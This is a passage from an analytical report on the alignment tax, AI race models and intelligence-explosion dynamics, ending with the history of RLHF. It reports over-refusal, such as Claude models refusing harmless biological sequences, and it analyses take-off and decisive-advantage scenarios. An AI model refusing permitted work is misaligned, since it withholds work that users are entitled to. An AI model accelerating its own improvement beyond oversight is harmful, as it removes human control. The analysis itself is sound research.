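If no rule penalises unsafe methods, a safer method's capability gain must exceed the alignment tax multiplied by the switching cost. Models of AI races help explain how large an advantage a cautious developer needs, and tests on existing AI systems give a rough idea of the size of the alignment tax.

### What caution costs in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

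The teams' *enmity*, e, measures how much they mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a rival has a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.6. A team that insists on total safety needs a capability above 1.6 to win, an advantage of more than 0.6. If the rival drops all precautions, its score rises to 1 and the cautious team needs an advantage of more than 1.

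Whether the rival would do that depends on its enmity, e. If the cautious team has a capability of 1.6, the rival can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.4, which gives it about a 40% chance of success. Losing is worth 1 − e to the rival, so it cuts safety only if e is above 0.6. More generally, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its capability lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Against a completely hostile rival, a team with a lead of 0.6 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

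The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
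| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In these cases, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they have some information rather than none. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, which amounts to lowering the alignment tax.

We can convert the model's units to the terms of the inequality if we treat capability as the logarithm of effective compute. Subtracting one unit for total safety is then the same as dividing effective compute by t. With t = 2, an advantage of 1 is a twofold gain and an advantage of 0.6 is a gain of about 1.5 times. These figures are minimums because the model has no switching cost.

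But in the model, only one team has the advantage. If every team adopts the same safer method and gets the same gain, no team's lead grows, and each can still get ahead by cutting back on safety. Publishing a better method may therefore get it widely used without giving any developer a larger lead that would let it be more careful.

### When cheaper safety buys more performance

In the 2013 model, even a tiny lead in score guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let the chance of winning depend less sharply on performance. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning. They also qualify the earlier result about information, finding that public information is usually less risky than private information. States that learn each other's capabilities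 may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close.

A lower alignment tax can also improve safety less than expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a breakthrough that lets companies align many of their systems with little loss of performance. Companies may use it to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk, rather than safer systems with the same performance, much as drivers with seatbelts may drive faster. Competition can eliminate the whole safety benefit this way.

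The exception is a company already so close to the highest performance it can reach that more would be prohibitively expensive. It can't use the improvement for anything else, so all of it goes into safety. Modeling Cooperation reaches the odd conclusion that safety improvements may help most when companies don't care about safety, because such companies are already at that point. For more careful companies, only the largest improvements are certain to help. In the model, a safety improvement can also raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

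A method could therefore pass the lower limit and still improve safety less than hoped if developers can trade its safety for performance after adopting it. The danger is smaller when the safety tax is low, because developers then gain little by cutting safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar result for subsidies that bring rivals' capabilities closer together. Developers stay careful even when evenly matched if safety reduces performance only slightly, but they cut safety if it reduces performance a lot, which the paper considers more likely.

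Developers who have fallen behind may need a larger advantage before they adopt a safer method. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk, and falling behind drove them towards unsafe development. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

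### How the tax changes as AI improves

The lower limit also depends on how capable AI has become. In *Safety tax functions*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the safety tax as varying with capability. He defines it at each level of capability as the amount developers must have invested in safety to keep the technology safe, divided by their investment in capability.

Some safety problems have a solution that engineers can reuse with little effort, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others need continuing work, as computer security does, because each advance in the technology opens new ways to attack it. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to have some of both. In that case, the safety tax rises to a peak while the main problem is unsolved, then falls to a lower, lasting level. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately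 superintelligent.

A developer that spends $1 on safety for every $10 on capability pays a 10% tax. On a fixed budget, this leaves 1/1.1 of its money for capability, so t is roughly 1.1. A tax of 300% would make t about 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t is 1.1 today, 4 at the peak and 1.5 afterwards, while the switching cost stays at 1.5. The lower limit then rises from 1.65 to 6 and falls to 2.25. Developers would adopt a method with a threefold gain today, but not if it first appeared at the peak.

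If they had adopted the safer method earlier, they might keep it through the peak. At t = 4, a threefold gain gives it 0.75 times the performance of the unsafe method, so switching back would improve performance by a factor of 1.33. That is less than the switching cost of 1.5, assuming the cost is the same in both directions. Early adoption could therefore keep a temporarily uncompetitive method in use, at least until unsafe methods pull further ahead.

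The tax also depends on how much risk people accept, since a stricter standard requires more safety work. For AI the difference could be very large, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Part of the tax is research that only has to be done once. If the first developer publishes its safety research, later ones need only apply it, so the minimum capability gain may be smaller for them.

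### What safety costs today's models

The simplest way to measure the tax is to test the same model before and after safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) did this with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. Training on a safety dataset called SafeChain lowered the model's average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%, while training on another, DirectRefusal, lowered it by 30.91%. DirectRefusal also made the model safer than SafeChain did, so the developer had to choose between more safety and more accuracy. On two other models, DirectRefusal lowered scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, by about 15 points.

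Some of this loss seems to come from poorly matched data. Developers often take examples of safe reasoning from a different model or from people, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the unfamiliar style may damage the model's reasoning. Rewriting the examples in the DirectRefusal dataset to resemble the model's own output raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the original set, and kept the safety benefit. The more the original examples differed from the model's output, the more accuracy the model lost. A large measured loss may therefore be due more to a crude technique than to an unavoidable trade-off.

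In other tests, models lost more willingness to answer than ability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on questions about culture. Models with more alignment training refused more of the sensitive questions, but the average score of the answers they did give rose from about 0.48 for untuned models to 0.66 for fully tuned ones. This doesn't prove that safety training improves accuracy, because the same training also teaches a model to follow instructions. Among the 17 aligned models of known size, the alignment tax had no clear relation to size.

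In commercial models, the cost of refusals varies widely even within one company. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave Anthropic's models biological sequences to screen, some of them for toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxins, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. These extra refusals would hinder a biologist much more than a programmer who never asks about proteins.

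The loss of capability from safeguards is even more concentrated in Anthropic's 2026 flagship models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of their safety documentation, lists the three subjects that trigger them: biology, cyber capabilities and the development of frontier models. When a request triggers the safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 visibly takes over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that programs accessing the model directly were refused outright unless they had arranged a fallback. Independent testers therefore had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the product with its refusals and fallbacks. Most users lose almost no capability, but those whose work triggers the safeguards lose the whole difference between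 two generations of model.

None of these results gives a value for t. To convert a 7% loss of accuracy into t, researchers would have to find how much computing power an unaligned model needs to match the aligned model's score. If it needs half as much, t = 2. They would also have to check that the loss comes from safety and not from an existing weakness. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned and unaligned versions on harmless requests, so that a model's existing weakness in a language isn't counted as a loss caused by alignment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and do not justify assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

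A more basic limitation is that the tests mostly measure how much performance an ordinary model loses when it is made to refuse harmful requests. They provide little evidence about how much performance would be lost by building AI differently so that people could understand or verify it.

For additions to the dominant method, though, the lower limit may be very low. The technique in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data. It needs no new algorithm or network design, and seems to affect general capabilities only marginally. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and reduces performance little, which corresponds to a low s and a low t. If both are 1.05, for example, a gain of just over 1.1 is enough. For a complete replacement, both factors could be several times larger,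 and nobody appears to have measured them.

### Adoption, a safety lead and dominance

How much better a method must be also depends on what its inventors want to achieve. If they want most developers to use it, it only has to pass the lower limit, and they can give it to everyone. If they want one careful developer to have time for safety work, that developer must keep the method to itself. A decisive strategic advantage also requires secrecy and usually a much longer lead.

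If the leader and its followers are otherwise equal, a lead of a given length requires the following gains after tax. The 20x rate is MIRI's forecast of catch-up progress, and 10x is a lower figure for comparison:

| Length of lead | Followers improve 10x a year | Followers improve 20x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 4 months | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| 1 year | 10x | 20x |
| 3 years | 1,000x | 8,000x |

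A single breakthrough could plausibly give a company a lead of a few months, since companies occasionally find tenfold improvements. A lead of several years would need a long series of secret breakthroughs, or rivals who catch up much more slowly.

### Kokotajlo on slow take-offs and leads

Many people associate a decisive strategic advantage with a hard take-off. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a slow take-off could also produce one. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

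He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Warships built in 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo thought one project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. Investors or governments could also pay for years of secret research, so the leader would not have to sell its discoveries. The leader could use everything its rivals published while keeping its own ideas private, and so move further ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that some project would be able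 to dominate at 30% or more.

In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart.

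If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has 100 ideas its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. If the rival's pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the lead falls to less than two months, even if the leader's private stock grows to 150 ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow take-off would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

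Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if research was concentrated enough, for instance if one company did 30% of the relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. A reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a model based on ideas would probably be better. In that case, as the lead in time shrank, the leader could still become strong enough to dominate its rivals but would have less time to make its AI safe.

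### What the leads of 2026 could pay for

A top AI company's lead can disappear within days. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 was the most capable public model "by a healthy margin" when Anthropic released it on September 1, 2026. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. On September 7, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave both models 53 points in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58.

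Open models, which anyone can download, were further behind. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other open models. The gap in points doesn't translate directly into months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies use only internally, so a company may have a larger lead than its products suggest, or a rival may already have caught up in secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the longer capabilities stay hidden, the harder it is for companies to keep to a safe pace, because one of them can build a larger lead before the others respond.

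A four-month lead would allow a useful amount of safety work. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power spent on capability research causes a delay of roughly four months, so a lab with that lead could make this cut throughout and still finish level with a rival going at full speed. Moving the freed computing power to safety would raise safety's share from 5% to 30%, and by the model's formula safety knowledge would then grow about 1.7 times as fast. A two-week lead would allow very little of this.

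The leader must also want to use its lead to slow down for safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company slightly ahead can slow down to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a company that cares only about profit would still race.

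In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models safely. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead would be hard to achieve given how close its rivals were in September, although Anthropic did pause some higher-risk training in August.

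Leads between companies are far too short to give a decisive strategic advantage at close to the present pace of progress. The American lead over China is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but only at the lower end, which assumes progress 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. By the argument in his review, the lead would probably shrink before progress became that fast.

A safer method can be generally adopted without any company having a lead, and close competition may even help. If followers improve tenfold a year, a method that makes its user 1.5 times more capable, after accounting for its alignment tax, gives that user about two months of extra progress. Among companies that overtake each other within weeks, two months could decide who is ahead, so rivals would have a strong reason to copy the method. A method with an alignment tax of 1.5 and no gain to offset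 it would put a company about two months behind, and few would adopt it voluntarily.

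## How large a gain would cause a hard take-off

The upper limit, U, depends on how much AI contributes to AI research when the gain arrives. The more of the research AI does, the more a better method also improves the search for the next one.

### AI that improves its own software

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research and the lab buys no new chips. If the lab's software (its algorithms, training data and code) becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which doubles its research effort. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more effort to find.

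Economists describe the balance between these two effects by a number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. (This is not the r used earlier for the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.) In the automated lab, each doubling of software quality also doubles research effort. If r is 2, the extra effort can offset the added difficulty of two software doublings, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.5, it offsets the added difficulty of only half a doubling, so the next one takes longer. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same time.

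In a common model, research effort is E, the software level is A, and the yearly growth rate of software is proportional to:

**E^a × A^(−b)**

Here a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^a. The rate returns to its old value once A has risen by a factor of 2^(a/b), so r = a/b. In the automated lab, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b). Progress speeds up if a > b, or equivalently if r > 1.

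This can be gradual. For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, then r is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, software quality in the model becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. If a is 0.35 instead, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before.

### What a single gain does

A new method with a capability gain of g multiplies the software level by g, so in the automated lab it multiplies the growth rate by g^(a−b). For a tenfold gain, using the same illustrative numbers:

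- if a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, later progress is 10^0.1 = 1.26 times as fast
- if a = 0.35 and b = 0.5, later progress is 10^(−0.15) = 0.71 times as fast.

In the second case the lab has jumped ahead, but it has used up ideas it would have found later, so its progress slows. In both cases the gain moves the lab further along the path it was already on, and doesn't turn progress that is slowing down into progress that speeds up. If the lab's software was doubling every six months, a tenfold gain skips about a year and a half of progress in the first case and almost two years in the second.

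A method that changes r can do that with a much smaller gain. Suppose a method has a gain of 1.2 but also makes extra research effort more productive, raising a from 0.35 to 0.6. At first, progress is only about 2% faster. After software has improved another thousandfold, progress is twice as fast as at the start. With the old value of a, it would have slowed to about a third of its starting speed.

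A modest gain could also let AI take over research that people still do. Suppose people have been doubling software quality every six months, and a method with a small gain lets AI replace them and supply a hundred times their research effort. Even with r at 0.7, progress becomes 100^0.35 = 5 times as fast. Software improves more than a hundredfold in the first year, compared with fourfold at the old pace. Progress then slows, but it stays above the old pace until software has improved about 46,000-fold.

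The first year of that example contains about 3.4 years of ordinary software progress even though r is below 1, while the lab with r at 1.2 takes years to speed up noticeably. So r > 1 is neither necessary for a hard take-off nor enough to make one happen soon. The size of a gain alone doesn't determine whether it would cause a hard take-off either. A gain of 1.2 that automates research or raises r may be more dangerous than a gain of 10 that does neither.

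### Estimates of r and of take-off speed

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Their estimates, about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, fall on opposite sides of the dividing line, and neither is for language models. Both also describe research by people, who differ from AIs doing research in what they find easy and how much they can learn from a failed experiment.

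*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models progress from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. It holds hardware fixed, whereas Tom Davidson's earlier forecast of about three years from partial to full automation included growth in hardware. The model has three inputs: r (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2), the initial speed-up from automation (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8), and the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 factors of ten).

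Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gave a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of extra computing power. The estimates assume full automation happens, and the inputs are partly guesses.

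The limit on software is probably the least well supported of the three. It came from interviewees' guesses about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. A coauthor agreed in the comments that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Other forecasters expected less. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's, because the forecasters also had to allow for the chance that AI wouldn't automate research by then.

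Even three years of progress in one year could be too fast for governments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to handle problems such as creating new laws and institutions far faster than human institutions are designed to, with no time for slow trial and error. A legislature that normally takes two years to pass a law would face six years' worth of change before it finished.

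### Machines, experiments and narrow skills

Better software does not give a lab more machines to test ideas on. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went into final training runs, and experiments took most of the rest. If a hundred times as many AI researchers share the same machines, many of them will have to wait to run their experiments.

Suppose research effort depends equally on AI researchers and a fixed stock of machines for experiments, so that it grows with the square root of each. A tenfold software gain then raises effort only 3.2 times. Even if r is 1.4, the feedback strength is only 0.7, below the level of 1 at which progress begins to accelerate. But if better software also makes each experiment need less compute, the same machines can run more experiments, which restores some of the feedback's strength.

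The evidence on how far researchers can substitute for computing power is contradictory. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data from four AI companies. Researchers and computing power are good substitutes in the first model, but in the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, a lab needs both together. Which model is right depends on whether tests on small models can adequately replace frontier experiments, and the data don't show whether they can.

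*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways a gain can fail to spread. Some algorithms only help large models. In an extreme case, once algorithms have outpaced the computing power available for training, improving them adds nothing until the lab gets more chips. Even an enormous gain from such a method would take effect only as fast as new data centres were built.

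AI may also improve one part of training while another stays the same. If two parts each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Making that part infinitely efficient would double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of whatever AI can't improve.

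The acceleration could also be limited to narrow skills. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at messier work, although a narrow system might also discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

This complicates Demski's proposal to fix slop by making AI reason well where its answers are hard to check. Poor judgement may be part of what keeps the feedback weak. If so, a method that improved judgement could strengthen the feedback more than a much larger gain in coding would, even if it also made AI more useful for safety research.

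An explosion is still possible if software feedback is weak. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chip factories. These loops are slower because factories take time to build and equip. But they relieve the shortage of machines that holds back the software loop, so the three together can accelerate when software alone would not. A take-off that depends on new factories would give people more warning.

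### The time each round takes

The formula for growth treats improvement as continuous, as if each small advance immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a lab has to design, train and test a new model before using it for research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Ord proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each round takes at least a week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, however large r is. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so he regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case.

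One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until they reach infinite speed after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed stays finite, but the difference would hardly matter to a regulator. The first five doublings still take just under four years, and after that speed doubles every month, or increases about 4,000-fold in a year.

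Ord likewise points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress. He also expects capability to level off eventually, perhaps well below any ultimate limit on intelligence, but that could happen long after people could no longer keep up.

The size of a gain is also a poor guide to danger because it leaves out generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose AI researchers can apply either of two methods repeatedly. One doubles capability each round but needs a new six-month training run every time. The other adds 30% each round but takes a month, because it updates the existing model. After a year, the first has multiplied capability by 4 and the second by 23. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, which would probably be easier to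 measure than r.

### Whether the feedback sustained itself in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI research was to accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale by the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. On this scale, multiplying effective compute by ten adds about 15 points. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

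**return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1**

The return to research is the same idea as r. It is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both seem to have grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. ECI rises 6.5 points when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). With a return of 1, acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

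The best available evidence suggests less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, which gives a feedback strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

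They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in their own work.

But the result also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate of 3x a year for pre-training. Putting the other estimates from earlier in the report into their formula, with research effort still growing threefold a year, gives:

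| Algorithmic progress per year | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Strength if AI doubled research effort | Strength if AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 24% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3x | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6x | 9% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10x | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

If the engineers' fourfold estimate were right, the feedback would already sustain itself at 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all training. If AI has only doubled research effort, none of these rates is high enough to sustain it. The calculation is therefore fairly reassuring, but mainly because the fourfold estimate is so doubtful.

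An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Suppose each of the first eight points added 4% to research effort. To reach a fourfold total, each of the last eight must have added about 14%, just under the 15% needed at 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

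Other evidence points in the same direction but doesn't give a usable number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code isn't the same as more progress. Anthropic also compared research decisions, which is a more direct test. Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

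AI systems also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging tasks. One would expect roughly this pattern before a growth spurt, with AI strong on the parts of research that are easy to check.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows the company finds AI researchers worth paying for, but it also means research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithms are improving faster too, the return to research has fallen, and each ECI point must add more than 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

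Progress can also become very fast before the feedback reaches a strength of 1. In the same model, feedback of strength m multiplies the long-run growth from adding people and machines by 1/(1 − m). A strength of 0.5 doubles that growth, and a strength of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. A safer method that raised the strength from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore make long-run progress five times as fast without making it self-sustaining.

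Measuring a strength above 1 also wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun. Ord points out that whether growth runs away depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress, and labs can only measure the relation so far. A strength above 1 might fall later as experiments became a bottleneck, and one below 1 might rise. He would still count such measurements as evidence, though limited, especially near 1, where small errors change the answer.

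### Why the upper limit may fall

In one case, Cunningham and colleagues' figures do give a rough value for U. Suppose a hard take-off begins when AI can fully automate AI research, and that this requires D more ECI points than the best current system has. Since a gain of g adds 6.5 × ln g points, a new method gets there in one step if g is at least e^(D/6.5):

| ECI points to full automation | Gain that covers the distance at once |
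|---|---|
| 30 | 100x |
| 15 | 10x |
| 7 | 2.9x |
| 3 | 1.6x |

Nobody knows what D is. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but automation may also arrive gradually, with no single point at which it is complete. Full automation might not cause a hard take-off if experiments limit the pace of progress. The pattern in the table still holds wherever the dangerous level is, since a smaller gain is enough to reach it as the frontier gets closer.

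The lower limit doesn't fall in the same way, and may rise for a time if the alignment tax rises. With the earlier example's lower limit of 3, the acceptable range disappears once the frontier is about 7 points from automation. At the current growth in effective compute of about fifteenfold a year, ordinary progress would reach automation roughly five months later. In those last months, a safer method good enough to be adopted would bring automation forward only slightly, but labs would cover the remaining distance in one jump, with no intermediate systems to learn from. Any overhang would make the jump larger.

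The limit could also rise if easy software improvements ran out or if progress came to depend more on new chips. People can raise it deliberately as well, for example through the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for AI used in AI research, which would effectively set a minimum generation time. A company could release a model built with a much better method, but it would have to wait before using that model to look for the next method.

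## Whether researchers can choose the size of a gain and keep the safety attached

An acceptable range of gains is useful only if researchers can aim for it. They would have to predict how much a method will improve AI, and the method would have to stay safe when developers with other priorities adopt it. The best historical test is RLHF, the training method based on human feedback, because safety researchers developed it and the leading labs adopted it.

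### The gain from RLHF

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to give AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A formula that roughly captures what people want often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the people. Christiano and colleagues linked this problem to the broader worry that AI might pursue objectives that differ from human values.

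In the method developed by Christiano and his colleagues, a person watches two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. One network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward for training another. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People judged less than 1% of what the AI did, so the method took little enough of their time to be practical for the most advanced systems of the day. Christiano and his colleagues thought reinforcement learning would be useful for many more tasks if it could handle vague goals, so they expected some gain in capability from the start.

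The size of that gain was hard to foresee. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that a mid-2017 prototype built on an older kind of language model didn't look promising enough to scale up. Another team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors writing and ranking answers. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640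 for GPT-3 itself.

If we use model size as a proxy for computing power, RLHF had a gain of more than 100 at giving customers what they asked for. But it made the model worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, which amounts to a gain of less than 1. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pre-training, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on several tests. Because the gain depended so much on the measure, someone aiming for a gain between 3 and 10 would have had trouble telling whether they had achieved it.

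RLHF's hundredfold gain with GPT-3 was far above the upper limit of 10 in the earlier example, yet no hard take-off followed. RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, and GPT-3 was not doing AI research.

The safety benefits were real but limited. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test. When it had to work only from a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues rightly saw the low alignment tax as good news for adoption. But RLHF trains a model to do whatever its raters reward, so it makes the model safe only to the extent that they can recognise safety and reward it.

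### The effect on the race

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years after Christiano had left the company. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

Oliver Habryka argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's impact to its free chat interface and to the public not knowing how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

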